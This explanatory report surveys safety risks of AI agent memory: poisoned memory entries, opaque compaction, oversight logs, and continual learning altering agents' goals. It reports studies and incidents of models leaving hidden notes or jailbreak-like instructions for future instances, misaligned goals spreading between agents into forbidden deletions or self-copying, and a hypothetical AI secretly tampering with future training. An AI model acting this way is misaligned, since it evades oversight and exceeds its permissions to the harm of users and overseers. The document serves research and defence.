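The main drawback is wrongly rejected content. Models that reviewed their own requests rejected 9 to 14% of harmless ones, and two small, cheap reviewers rejected 8 to 32%. On ordinary tasks, GPT-5.4 averaged 99% with undefended searchable conversations and 83% with PerMIT when it reviewed its own requests. The other three models did better with PerMIT than without it, but PerMIT also searches memory differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the approvals. Nobody measured how much time people would spend on them.

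PerMIT establishes where a value came from and who approved it, but not whether it is true. A false phone number looks just like a real one. Approvals also don't cover the purpose, the time or the other values in the same tool call. An agent could therefore combine an approved address with a separately approved document that the user never meant to send there.

PerMIT can also collect approvals for shared memory. An entry becomes available without further review once enough users or agents (ten in the experiment) have endorsed it. None of the 12 planted instructions got enough endorsements, but the filtering may have removed useful knowledge too. On customer-support tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 65% with no shared knowledge, 80% with the approved entries and 88% with unfiltered ones. Reviewers built on the same model may also make the same mistakes, and in simulations by Jiang and colleagues,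 correlated errors raised the risk of approving poisoned entries.

### When poisoned content has spread

Deleting a planted entry may not remove its influence. By the time someone finds it, the harness may have copied its content into summaries, search indexes, lessons for future tasks or other users' memories. The survey describes an experiment with agents that learned new skills from their earlier work. Removing the harmful skills restored little of the lost performance. Removing every skill derived from them as well restored more, but not all of it, and required knowing exactly which skills those were.

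A system called LinEra records everything the model could read when it wrote each memory, so that deleting a source makes every memory derived from it unreadable. How much is lost depends heavily on how much text goes into each memory. When the model summarized whole sessions, deleting 1% of the conversation turns erased 73.0% of the derived memories and cut the score on later questions from 27.8 to 13.8. When it summarized four turns at a time, the same deletion erased 3.8% of them, and the score fell from 31.8 to 30.7. Developers who expect to clean up after attacks therefore have a reason to keep memories small and separate.

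An operator can also restore a copy of the whole memory from before the attack. This avoids tracing each memory derived from the planted one, but it works only if the operator knows when the poisoning began. It also discards legitimate memories saved after the copy was made, unless the operator can recover them separately.

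## What overseers can read, trace and erase

Deleting a planted note, or restoring a copy of memory from before an attack, works only if someone can find the note, read it and work out what else came from it. How hard that is depends on how the system stores the information. A person can read *legible memory*, such as text, but not *opaque memory*, such as encrypted data or changed weights.

Several people may need to read it: the user, the product's developer, the company that runs the model, and an investigator after something has gone wrong. They often have access to different things.

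| Form of memory | Who can read it | Tracing a change to its source | Removing it completely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | Anyone with access to the file or settings page | Possible if the harness saved the source with the note | Easy for one note, harder for copies and for notes derived from it |
| Encrypted compaction item | The company that holds the key | Only by going back to the original transcript, if someone kept it | The developer can delete the whole item but not one fact inside it |
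| Vector store | Anyone with access, if the store keeps the text beside the vectors | Possible if each entry has a link to its source | Possible if software deletes both the text and its vector |
| Cached internal activity | Nobody, in any useful sense | Possible on a company's own server, by matching cache IDs to saved states | Easy for the server's operator, but outside customers can't confirm it |
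| Changed weights | Nobody, except indirectly by testing the model | Very hard, because updates from many interactions mix together | Only by returning to older weights, which also removes later learning |

A note that overseers can easily read may still be hard to remove, because its contents may already appear in a dozen summaries. A server operator can wipe a cache even if nobody can read it.

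A vector store keeps an *embedding* of each memory, a list of numbers that lets software search for texts with similar meanings. If the store also keeps the original text and gives it to the model, overseers can read the memory about as easily as an ordinary file. The memory is opaque if the system keeps only the numbers and the model works from them directly.

Shah and Kathrotia suggest two workarounds that developers can use after a rollback if they can't inspect a commercial provider's cache. The harness can resend the full prompt without relying on anything the server saved, or it can put new text at the start so that the prompt no longer matches an old cache.

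What a model has learned is hardest for overseers to read, trace and erase when it is stored in changed weights. Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes a hypothetical coding assistant whose weights change as users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. After six months, its weights differ from the ones its developer evaluated, and no file lists what the model learned or from whom. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that such updates may also change a model's goals.

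Tracing an agent's harmful behavior to its source takes work even when the memory is text. *MemAudit* (2026) proposes a method that starts from the behavior, looks for the stored memories that caused it, and removes them. The method can't start until someone notices the harm. It can also delete useful memories by mistake, and it can fail when an attacker has planted many entries.

### OpenAI's encrypted compaction items

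OpenAI already offers developers a form of opaque memory. According to OpenAI's *Compaction* documentation, a developer sets a length, such as 200,000 tokens, at which OpenAI's server compacts the conversation, even partway through a reply. The server then sends the developer a *compaction item*, a block of encrypted data that carries the important state and reasoning into later requests. OpenAI describes the item as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable."

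The most specific account of what goes into the item is a passage from OpenAI's documentation, which a developer quoted in the company's forum thread *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*. According to that passage, compaction keeps all the user's messages word for word and replaces the model's replies, tool calls, tool results and reasoning with a single encrypted item.

This preserves a user's rules much better than an ordinary summary does. An instruction such as "Don't delete anything until I tell you to" would remain in the context word for word. A rule that the agent read in a policy file would not be protected in this way, because file contents are a tool result.

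The November 2026 version of the documentation is less definite, stating only that the compacted window "can also include retained items from the previous window." OpenAI also tells developers who use automatic compaction that they can speed up requests by dropping everything before the latest compaction item. Doing so removes the user's earlier messages too, and whatever remains of the user's rules is then inside the encrypted item.

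The item can hold tool definitions as well as a record of the conversation. If a developer adds a tool partway through, automatic compaction saves its definition in the item, and the model can keep using the tool. Someone who later reviews the saved request may therefore not see every tool the model could call. For some external tool servers, the item keeps only a label, and the developer has to supply the address and login details again.

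OpenAI gives efficiency and privacy as reasons for the design. The item uses fewer tokens than the history it replaces, which reduces cost and delay. The developer can store it and send it back with the next request, so OpenAI doesn't need to keep the conversation, and customers with zero data retention can use the feature.

Privacy explains why the developer holds the item, but not why the developer can't read it, since OpenAI could return a plain-text summary without storing anything either. A more likely reason for the encryption is that the item includes the model's reasoning, which OpenAI also encrypts elsewhere in the interface.

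As a result, nobody outside OpenAI can check what compaction kept. Developers can see the encrypted item arrive and can read the messages left in plain text, along with the full earlier history if they saved a copy. In the forum thread, one developer reported that OpenAI's dashboard showed only a list of inputs and no sign of the compaction. The developer then asked the model about something that survived only in the encrypted item and got a completely accurate answer. This was a single informal test, and asking about a fact one remembers can't uncover a rule that everyone has forgotten. Another participant recommended compacting only the oldest turns, because developers can't observe the quality of the result.

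Users see whatever the app shows them, normally the old transcript, which doesn't reveal what the encrypted item contains. OpenAI can technically read the item, because its servers must decrypt it for the model to continue from it, but under zero data retention the company doesn't keep a copy. After an incident, the developer may have the item but be unable to read it, so an investigator would need the developer to supply it and OpenAI to decrypt it.

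### The Loss of Oversight report

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, has warned that memory in general may become harder to read. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) examines what people rely on to audit and monitor AI systems and investigate incidents. It draws on interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, government, nonprofits and universities, and treats memory design as one of five sources of evidence about a system.

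Current systems store memories and communicate with other systems in text, which makes oversight easier. Future systems might instead store memories as vectors or keep updating their weights between sessions. Encrypted compaction items fall somewhere between text and these alternatives, because the company that runs the model may be able to read them but its customers can't.

According to Taylor's summary of the report, a threat rated "likely" has a 55 to 75% chance of reaching its listed severity before AI fully automates AI research and development. The highest of the four severity levels, "extremely high," is for problems that would substantially compromise a source of oversight and leave no clear fallback. The summary includes only the threats rated highest for severity and likelihood, and it has a section on changes to memory and learning. The ratings are expert judgments rather than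 measurements, and they don't extend to systems far more capable than people.

AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists several disputes among the experts, including whether models that reason in internal states will replace models that reason in text. This also matters for memory, because a model that reasons in internal states might pass its state to the next session without writing anything a person could read. AISI considers existing oversight methods largely effective for today's systems, but it is concerned that developers don't routinely track many of the properties these methods depend on, so the loss of one could go unnoticed.

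Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers keep memory and reasoning in text where possible, and keep logs detailed enough to reproduce and investigate worrying behavior.

On December 2, 2026, AISI published an update on *monitorability*, which its *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report, based on AISI's tests of leading models before release, that many of the properties monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. The headline result covers monitorability as a whole, with no separate figure for memory, so it supports the general warning more than the specific one about vectors and weights.

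### When readable memory misleads

People can check text, but it can still be wrong or incomplete. For example, the billing agent's note about unchecked invoices was readable but no longer included its limits.

Google's tool for moving memories from other assistants into Gemini, launched in March 2026, raises a similar problem. *A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026) describes Google's demonstration, in which a user pastes in a "User Onboarding Memory Log" compiled from months of chats with another assistant. Gaertner objects that such a log records what a system inferred the user meant more than what the user said. The user can read every line but can't check which remark it came from. Moving the log also creates a second copy, so deleting the memories from the old assistant no longer removes them everywhere.

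A model can also write false instructions into readable memory. *OpenAI's models wrote instructions to their future selves* (Popular AI, 2026) recounts a disclosure OpenAI made on September 16. While training an unreleased model in the Astra family, OpenAI found 27 compaction summaries containing unauthorized instructions that resembled jailbreaks. At least one of these instructions changed the model's later behavior. OpenAI could find them because it could read the summaries, which a developer who receives only an encrypted item can't do.

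Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "fictional human oversight" for review that exists on paper but is done by people who lack the time, evidence, authority or incentive to judge independently. They recommend giving reviewers the primary evidence. For a memory note, that means the conversation or document it came from and a record of every change since.

### A log of every transfer

In November 2026, Shah and Kathrotia, two engineers at Google, proposed a log that would provide this evidence. Most existing logs record the prompts an agent receives and the tools it calls, but not how the harness moves information from one place to another, which is when a summary loses a rule or a memory loses its source. In one collection of failures by groups of agents, the best of three early methods identified the step that caused the failure in only 14.2% of cases.

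The proposed log covers eight kinds of transfer:

- observation, when the agent takes in a file, page or tool result
- context assembly, when the harness loads rules, tool descriptions and memories
- compaction
- writing to memory
- consolidation of memories
- action
- rollback to an earlier state
- delegation to another agent

The harness writes each record, because a model may misreport what it read or why it acted. The harness also keeps the records where the agent can't change them. Each record contains a *hash* of the previous one. A hash is a short code that software calculates from data, and it changes if the data changes. If anyone edits or removes a record, the hash in the next record no longer matches the record before it.

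Suppose a user asks an agent to sort an inbox and tells it not to delete anything without approval. At step 41, the harness compacts the history. The field groups below come from Shah and Kathrotia, and the values are made up.

| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| Place in the log | Compaction, session 7, step 41, 14:20, hash of the previous record |
| Who acted, and with what authority | A summarizing model, on the user's behalf, with no deletions approved |
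| What went in | IDs, hashes and labels for 3 user messages (trusted) and 60 emails (untrusted, private) |
| What came out | ID, hash and label of the summary, and a pointer to the full transcript |
| Checks and active rules | Email IDs: all present. "No deletions without approval": missing |
| Saved states and caches | Empty, because only actions and rollbacks use this part |

The harness can act on this record before the agent takes another step. Code can check the email IDs by matching them, but a summary might express the rule in different words, so a model judges whether the rule is still there. If it isn't, code blocks or repairs the summary. An investigator who later finds deleted emails can see that the rule disappeared at step 41.

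If a summary is labeled with the lowest trust level of any of its sources, one untrusted email makes the whole summary untrusted, including the user's own instructions. Shah and Kathrotia suggest summarizing trusted and untrusted text separately.

The records are more useful when a failure spans several sessions. Shah and Kathrotia describe an agent that reads a web page with a hidden instruction. The page is so long that it triggers compaction, and the summary drops one of the user's rules. The agent then saves part of the page to memory. In a later session, the harness loads the saved text and the agent takes a forbidden action. Finally, the harness restores the agent's files but leaves the old cache on the server.

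An investigator can start from the forbidden action and follow the IDs back to the note and then to the web page. The compaction record shows the lost rule, and the rollback record shows that the files were restored without a fresh cache. The investigator would see little beyond the action with only a log of tool calls.

An attacker can try to fake this history by planting text labeled as coming from a trusted source. In a study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, one such line defeated a simple source check in most of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged. The researchers fixed this by matching each tool result to the call that produced it and ignoring any source named in the text. An agent may still find a way to act that the harness doesn't log, an attacker may flood the log with events, and an operator with full control of the store can rewrite its own records.

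### Results from 240 test runs

Shah and Kathrotia built a working version and tested it on 240 multi-step runs. Half were normal. The other half contained deliberate faults, with 20 runs for each of six types:

- hidden instructions with a fake source
- rules lost in compaction
- memories that lost the limits on their authority
- approvals reused after a rollback
- rollbacks that left an old cache in place
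- subagents that exceeded their permissions or mishandled untrusted data

They compared their log with a record of tool calls and with records in OpenTelemetry format, an open standard for tracing what software does.

| Type of log | Faulty runs detected | Normal runs wrongly flagged | Faulty step identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry records | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
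| Transfer log, checks by code only | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Transfer log, all checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

Two of the 120 faulty runs went undetected with the full log. Checks by code alone missed ten, and in all ten a rewritten summary had lost a rule but kept every identifier. The OpenTelemetry records produced many false alarms because they don't include approvals, so a permitted action looked the same as a forbidden one.

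Removing the links between inputs and outputs reduced the share of faulty steps identified the most, from 98.3% to 48.3%. The share fell to 65.0% without the approvals and cache IDs, and to 83.3% without the comparison of text before and after a rewrite.

These results are less impressive than they look, because Shah and Kathrotia chose both the faults and the fields in the log, and each type of fault matches something the log records. The test shows that the log catches the failures its designers had in mind and that the two alternatives mostly don't, but it can't show how many failures in ordinary use are of some other kind. Shah and Kathrotia call for tests with live models in real products, and say that nobody has measured how well the check for lost rules works on real failures, or what it costs.

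The rest of the log takes little time to write and usually little space. Writing a record typically took 12.5 to 22.1 millionths of a second for seven of the eight kinds of transfer, and about 82 millionths for compaction. The average record was 524 bytes, so a run with 1,000 transfers produces about half a megabyte. A company with a million such runs a day would add about half a terabyte daily, plus the transcripts the records point to. Agents that work from screenshots need far more space, from hundreds of megabytes to gigabytes per 1,000 transfers, because a web page may change before anyone reviews it.

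### Keeping evidence and erasing personal data

The log depends on the original conversations remaining available. Shah and Kathrotia specify that for as long as a memory exists, the harness must keep any part of a session that contributed to it. If an assistant remembers someone's illness for five years, the company also has to keep the conversation about it for that long. Recording less could allow leaks. In a system they cite, preventing measured leaks from shared memory required recording 75 to 90% of the links between stored items and their sources.

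The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits this kind of retention by allowing a company to keep personal data only as long as its purpose requires. Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased without undue delay in several situations, such as when they withdraw the consent the company relied on. The exceptions include data that a company needs for legal claims or that EU or national law obliges it to keep. A general wish to be able to investigate future incidents isn't a listed exception, so the company would have to justify how long it keeps each kind of log.

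The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires providers of high-risk systems, and organizations that use them, to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, requires otherwise. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, but general chatbots and coding assistants mostly fall outside the category. The requirement isn't in force yet. ISRM, an organization for risk managers, reports that EU lawmakers moved the deadline for high-risk systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027.

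Six months may also be too short to trace where a saved memory came from. If an agent saves a planted note in January and acts on it in September, a company that kept its logs only for the legal minimum would have deleted the record of the note's source. The Act doesn't mention compaction or memory consolidation, so a company could keep its logs for the required time and still be unable to trace a rule lost in either process.

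Storing records and text separately removes part of the conflict. The permanent log can consist of IDs, labels and hashes, while the conversations are kept in an encrypted store with restricted access. When a user asks for erasure, the company deletes the conversation and leaves the record, which keeps the chain intact. An investigator could still learn that a memory came from an untrusted email, but not what the email contained. Shah and Kathrotia propose keyed hashes for identifiers, so that outsiders can't recover an identifier by hashing likely guesses.

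A record that the company can still connect to a person is generally still personal data in law. When the company deletes a conversation, it also has to delete the memories derived from it. Otherwise the assistant will keep using notes about the user after the evidence for them is gone.

Preserving chat logs as evidence can conflict with deleting them for privacy, as a copyright case against OpenAI shows. The New York Times and other publishers are suing the company, and they argued that ChatGPT's logs could show the model reproducing their articles. OpenAI normally removes a chat from its systems within 30 days after a user deletes it. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered the company to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including logs of chats that users had deleted. OpenAI objected that this conflicted with its privacy commitments. The order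 didn't affect business customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had no logs of theirs to preserve.

The order raised a further problem for users in Europe, because the GDPR's exception for legal obligations applies only to obligations under EU law or the law of an EU member state, so it doesn't cover a US court order. To keep Europeans' deleted chats, OpenAI would probably have had to rely on the exception for legal claims. The duty to preserve new logs ended on September 26, 2025, but OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside.

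## Testing and correcting a system that keeps learning

A log can show what went into an agent's memory, but finding out how the agent will behave with that memory requires testing. Developers do most of their testing before release, when the memory is empty.

*Continual learning* is lasting change in a system caused by its use after release. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, also includes what a model learns within one session, but this is lost when the session ends. Lasting learning either saves information outside the model, as ChatGPT's memory and OpenClaw's files do, or changes the model's weights. Changing the weights through everyday use is still mostly a research topic.

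### Two copies that pass the same test

Suppose a company builds a customer service agent that can issue refunds and save lessons from its work. Before release, testers send it 1,000 refund requests with its memory empty. It grants ten that it should have refused, and the company accepts this 1% error rate. Two shops each install a copy.

Customers at the first shop rate every chat. The agent refunds an angry customer for shoes worn for a month, gets five stars, and saves the note "Refunds lead to high ratings." At the second shop, a manager overrules a similar refund by another copy of the agent, which saves the note "Check the purchase date and condition before refunding." Six months later, when a customer at each shop wants to return a worn coat, the first copy gives a refund and the second declines.

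Pacchiardi and colleagues describe a system's reply y as a random draw from a distribution:

p(y | z, x)

Here x is the request and z is the system's internal state, including its memories and weights. Both copies had the same z at release, so one test covered both. After six months their states differ, and the same request can produce different replies. Repeating the original test on a fresh copy would give about 1% again, but it wouldn't show how either shop's copy now behaves. To measure that, the testers would need each shop's memory.

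Weight updates could cause a similar split. In Oxford AIGI's coding-assistant example, users sometimes object when the assistant refuses a request. Many have a legitimate reason, so an assistant that learns from user satisfaction may gradually refuse less, even without an attack.

### How a model's goals could change

In June 2026, a group of AI safety researchers argued that continual learning could also change a model's goals and values, which is a broader problem than a bad lesson about refunds. They described three ways this might happen.

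When a model keeps learning after release, the developer loses control over what it generalizes from. During training, the developer can remove tasks that reward cheating or manipulation, but a released model learns from whatever job it has. People who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time, and people in sales can become more manipulative. An agent that learns under the same incentives might change in similar ways.

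Reflection can also change an agent's goals. An agent on a long project has to ask whether its subgoals are worth pursuing, and some researchers expect it sometimes to question its main goals too. It might decide that several of its values are really cases of one simpler principle, much as a person might move from everyday morality to utilitarianism. If the agent saves that conclusion, it can influence every later session. Other researchers doubt that reflection will lead agents to question their main goals, because an agent can work out how to reach a goal without asking whether the goal is worthwhile.

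Values could also spread between copies. If thousands of copies share one memory, a conclusion that one of them saves can reach all the others.

How serious this becomes depends on how legible the updates are and how far they can take the system from the version its developer tested. If an agent has fixed weights and a ten-page notes file, its updates are legible and bounded, and deleting the file restores the tested version. If the weights themselves keep changing indefinitely, the updates are neither legible nor bounded. A small, fixed-size store of vectors would be bounded but opaque.

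The researchers consider unbounded, opaque updates much more dangerous, and think companies are somewhat unlikely to offer them to the public. Companies might still use such systems internally for difficult research, or release them if competitors did. Text memory also has a disadvantage, because an agent could copy its notes to another computer and start new agents with the same personality without stealing any weights.

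Continual learning could also undo precautions taken before release. A developer can remove dangerous information from the training data, but an agent that keeps learning may acquire it later, and an attacker could supply it in small pieces.

In Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (2025), Alex Mallen gives a reason to worry about harmful values in particular. An agent that wants long-term influence has a motive to write notes that give later copies the same aim, while an agent that only wants to finish its task does not. Memory could therefore favor influence-seeking values even if they are rare at first. If each affected session passes these values on to more than one later session on average, they become common.

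Mallen gave the example of an AI that occasionally objects to how its developer treats AI systems and records its objections in a memory people can't read. Over a long deployment, these objections might become a motive for secretly tampering with the training of future models. Mallen called the risk "currently speculative" because nobody had seen a clear example.

### Experiments with growing memories

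In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether ordinary work could make an agent less likely to refuse harmful requests. A coding agent built on the open-weight model Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through three rounds of a standard set of software problems and saved the strategies it had learned. The researchers then asked it to write malicious code.

| What the agent had in its context | Requests refused | Successful attacks |
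|---|---|---|
| No memory | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| Its saved strategies | 54.4% | 20.6% |
| The strategies, with an instruction to treat them only as references | 66.9% | 13.1% |

The drop in refusals overstates the harm, because in a quarter of cases the agent with memory neither refused nor produced a successful attack. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the strategies' content from the effect of adding more text about coding.

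In an experiment that resembled the two shops, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history in which some shortcut had earned good feedback. Leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, took the shortcut against the interests of the user or the business in more than 60% of cases, but they never did so without the memory. Because the researchers chose the histories, the results show how easily past success can mislead a model but don't measure how often this happens in practice.

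In a simulation of 100 customer service conversations, an agent built up its own history, and the researchers tested it on ten requests after every ten conversations. Its behavior was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds bring high ratings. A test at round 50 would have missed the problem.

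Weight changes had a more gradual effect. Shao and colleagues tested small open-weight models that trained on coding tasks they had generated themselves. Safety declined steadily over 200 training steps, although the tasks contained nothing openly harmful. Extra safety training afterward raised one model's share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. Because these models learned from their own tasks, the result is only indirect evidence about learning from users.

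A rise in violations over time doesn't prove that memory caused it. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example using emails from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. An email agent with memory committed more and more violations as it worked through one employee's mailbox, but so did an agent without memory. The emails became more numerous and more sensitive as the company neared collapse.

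To isolate the effect of memory, Al-Tawaha and colleagues kept the test questions the same and changed only the history. They replayed the first 200 interactions, froze the memory and asked 40 questions, then repeated the process with the first 400, and so on. They counted a violation only if the same model behaved safely without memory and they could trace the unsafe content to something it had retrieved.

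In simulated medical and university offices, systems that searched widely through old memories eventually committed violations on about 30 to 50% of questions. A system that kept only recent text mostly stayed between 10 and 20%. Shuffling the history left most of the increase in violations in place, so the amount of stored material mattered more than its order. The test included some questions chosen because they had caused violations in a pilot run, so these rates don't represent everyday use. Randomly chosen questions gave lower rates but the same upward trend.

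Al-Tawaha and colleagues also tested OpenClaw and a similar program with up to 20,000 tokens of routine notes in memory. In all seven combinations of model and program, agents exposed passwords and other credentials more often as the notes grew, and they never pointed out the problem. The risky instruction stayed the same throughout this test, so dilution may explain much of the increase.

The content of memory also matters, even when the amount isn't growing. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models memories of a user's traits, such as impatience or thrift, and then tasks where those traits shouldn't have mattered. The models chose worse tool settings in 38 to 83% of cases, compared with 5 to 12% when the memories were neutral. The researchers had refined the scenarios to provoke this failure, but the low rate with neutral memories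 makes it unlikely that extra text alone caused it. *MemEvoBench* (2026) also found that models became substantially less safe when misleading information built up over several rounds.

None of this shows that a model acquired a new goal. Most of the failures look like bad habits, misplaced information or neglected warnings.

### Goals that pass from one agent to another

Two further studies come closer to testing whether goals can spread. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had models run a simulated investment fund. The system message told the models to maximize profit, while other messages urged them to protect the environment. The researchers scored drift from 0 (all the money in stocks that fit the goal) to 1 (all of it in stocks that didn't).

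The older GPT-4o-mini drifted, but all the newer models showed near-zero drift for 30 steps. The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini, with its 30 steps of drifting in their context. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. Versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini that reasoned before acting usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently recovered.

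In a harder version, where the goal changed after 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps of taking over. Many of the other models invested new money correctly but didn't sell the old stocks. Menon and colleagues count this as drift, though it could also be a failure to clean up after the previous agent. In a simulated emergency room, where agents sorted a queue of patients, most models recovered fully, so inherited drift depends heavily on the task. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

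Das, Tay and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, tested a scenario closer to Mallen's. In one case, a system message led an agent to see a folder as a security threat. The agent could only read files, so it left a note in memory. Later, a new agent with ordinary instructions and permission to delete files found the note and deleted the folder, which held the team's only copy of its operating procedures.

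The study tested 11 models in 20 scenarios. The overall rates come from the 10 models that could complete every scenario. When the first agent's prompt stated the harmful goal, the goal passed to the second agent and led it to act in 58% of runs. The rate was 18% when the prompt described only the first agent's values, and zero when it was neutral.

Some notes stayed effective for a long time. The researchers ran up to 100 unrelated sessions between the two agents for ten pairings of model and scenario. Other notes accumulated in memory in eight of these pairings. The original note was still almost as effective at the end in five of the eight, but it lost its effect in the three with the most harmful goals. Screening notes with another model reduced the spread by about half. Removing the memory tool reduced it further but didn't stop it, because agents left notes in ordinary files.

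These results support only part of Mallen's argument. They show that one session's goal can direct a later agent that didn't start with it. But the researchers had to induce the goal, and they used an automated search to find prompts that worked, so the 18% figure doesn't measure how often this would happen naturally. They also didn't test whether the second agent would pass the goal on to many others, which would have to happen for a rare value to become common.

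Some evidence comes from outside such experiments. Das and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that an early version of a Claude model left "hidden notes to future instances of itself." In July 2026, agents in separate OpenAI test runs left notes for one another, which *Interactive Alignment* (2026) interprets as goals passing between runs. It remains a conjecture that a deployed model would develop a dangerous value through its own reflection and spread it across a shared memory.

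### How lasting memory could improve safety

Memory can also make good changes last. In the refund example, the manager corrected the second copy once and it behaved better for months. Das and colleagues saw something similar in one long test where the inherited goal was to copy the model to an outside computer. In the eleventh unrelated session, the agent noticed the note and saved a warning that it was malicious, and later agents stopped acting on it.

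*SafeCoEvo* (2026) proposes building this into agents deliberately. Its harness turns recent feedback into explicit safety knowledge that the agent can use on its next tasks. Over time, the accumulated experience also trains a separate model that judges risk. *Position* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning (training by reward), disputes the idea that a fixed system is safer, because as the world changes, such a system gets worse or needs people to intervene, and both carry risks. A system that keeps learning might adopt a new safety rule without full retraining, but Shao and colleagues' results suggest that corrections may last no better than the harmful lessons that follow them.

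An agent's memory could also give overseers more evidence. An agent that can save only a few lines from a long session has to decide what matters, and its choices may reveal priorities that don't show in its replies. An agent that remembers its actions could explain them better, if it is honest. However, an agent that knows people read its notes might write them with those readers in mind.

Memory would also make commitments possible. A stateless model can't keep a promise beyond the current session or check whether people have kept theirs. A developer could agree to consider the objections of an agent with memory, provided the agent reported them openly instead of acting on them. This is only an idea, and none of these experiments tested it.

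The most practical advantage of text memory is that people can remove it much more easily than they can undo changes to a model's weights. Mallen points out that a developer can almost always return an AI to its original state, and suggests clearing memory periodically or dividing it into separate stores so that a bad value can't spread to every copy of the AI. Both measures would also limit how far useful corrections spread.

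### Testing a system along its whole history

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose evaluating how a system changes over time instead of testing only the released version. A developer would run many copies through long simulated histories, some with ordinary users and some with attackers. The developer would periodically pause learning and test each copy's abilities and behavior. For the refund agent, the developer could simulate hundreds of shops with different customers and managers, and send each copy the same 1,000 requests every simulated month.

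The results would also be used to train a program that predicts how a real copy will change. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a simpler warning system that checks an agent's retrieved memories before the agent replies. It caught 97% or more of the violations in their two simulated offices, but its other scores imply that roughly half of its warnings were false alarms.

Testing every copy after every change would be far too expensive. With a million users, one memory update per user per day and 1,000 requests per test, the developer would have to run a billion test requests a day. The developer could instead test a random sample. If one copy in 1,000 has developed a serious problem, a sample of about 3,000 copies has a 95% chance of including at least one affected copy, because 1 − 0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.95. Testing a sample of that size monthly would take three million requests a month. However, it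 would involve running tests on users' private memories, and most of the affected copies would remain unidentified.

Building the histories also costs money. Al-Tawaha and colleagues' simulated offices each had about 4,000 interactions. Testing every 200 interactions means 20 tests, and replaying the history from the beginning for each test takes 42,000 interactions per memory system. Saving a copy of the memory at each stage would reduce this to 4,000. Repeating the tests also takes staff time, and Mallen notes that the people who would do it may be busy with the next model.

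Some important histories may be impossible to simulate. Mallen argues that a developer could create an artificial memory as large as a real one without reproducing the long chain of events that determined which notes survived. Pacchiardi and colleagues identify two related problems:

- Small differences may have large effects. As with weather, two nearly identical histories could lead to very different behavior, which would make long forecasts unreliable. The refund that changed Shao and colleagues' agent suggests that one event can be enough.
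- Some behavior may reinforce itself. Every simulated copy could settle into harmless habits, while a rare sequence of events leads a real copy into harmful ones that are hard to reverse.

Pacchiardi and colleagues don't know how common these problems are in real systems, and recommend testing today's memory features to find out. They also suggest designing more predictable systems, for example by limiting how much experience a copy can accumulate or pausing its learning when forecasts become unreliable.

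Oxford AIGI suggests requiring a new test whenever a system differs too much from the version that passed. For text memory, a developer could count new or changed notes, but a count would miss a single influential one. A system that learns during the tests could also learn to pass them without becoming safer. Al-Tawaha and colleagues avoided this by not saving any of the test questions to memory.

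### Weight updates in late 2026

At the start of 2026, Samuel Knoche wrote in *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* that no leading model could learn from use by changing its weights. One obstacle is the cost of giving each user a different set of weights. A server can process many users' requests together because they all use the same weights, and it would lose much of that efficiency if they didn't.

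Knoche considered two research designs especially promising. Titans, from Google, has a memory module that changes its own weights as it reads, and changes them more when the text is surprising. Hope, by the same researchers, lets most of the model change, with some parts updating faster than others. The largest versions trained from scratch had 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models have.

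Later work suggests that little has changed. *Learning on the Job* (July 2026) describes the weights of deployed agents as fixed and rarely updated, and notes that every update needs new evaluation and safety testing. It uses a separate memory instead of updating the weights. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (November 2026) compares changing an agent's context with changing its weights after deployment, and calls for more research on combining the two.

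As far as published work shows, the leading general-purpose products don't update their weights continuously as people use them. Smaller products may retrain often on user feedback, and companies may be testing more ambitious systems internally. Companies train new versions of their main models partly on user feedback, but they can test each version before releasing it.
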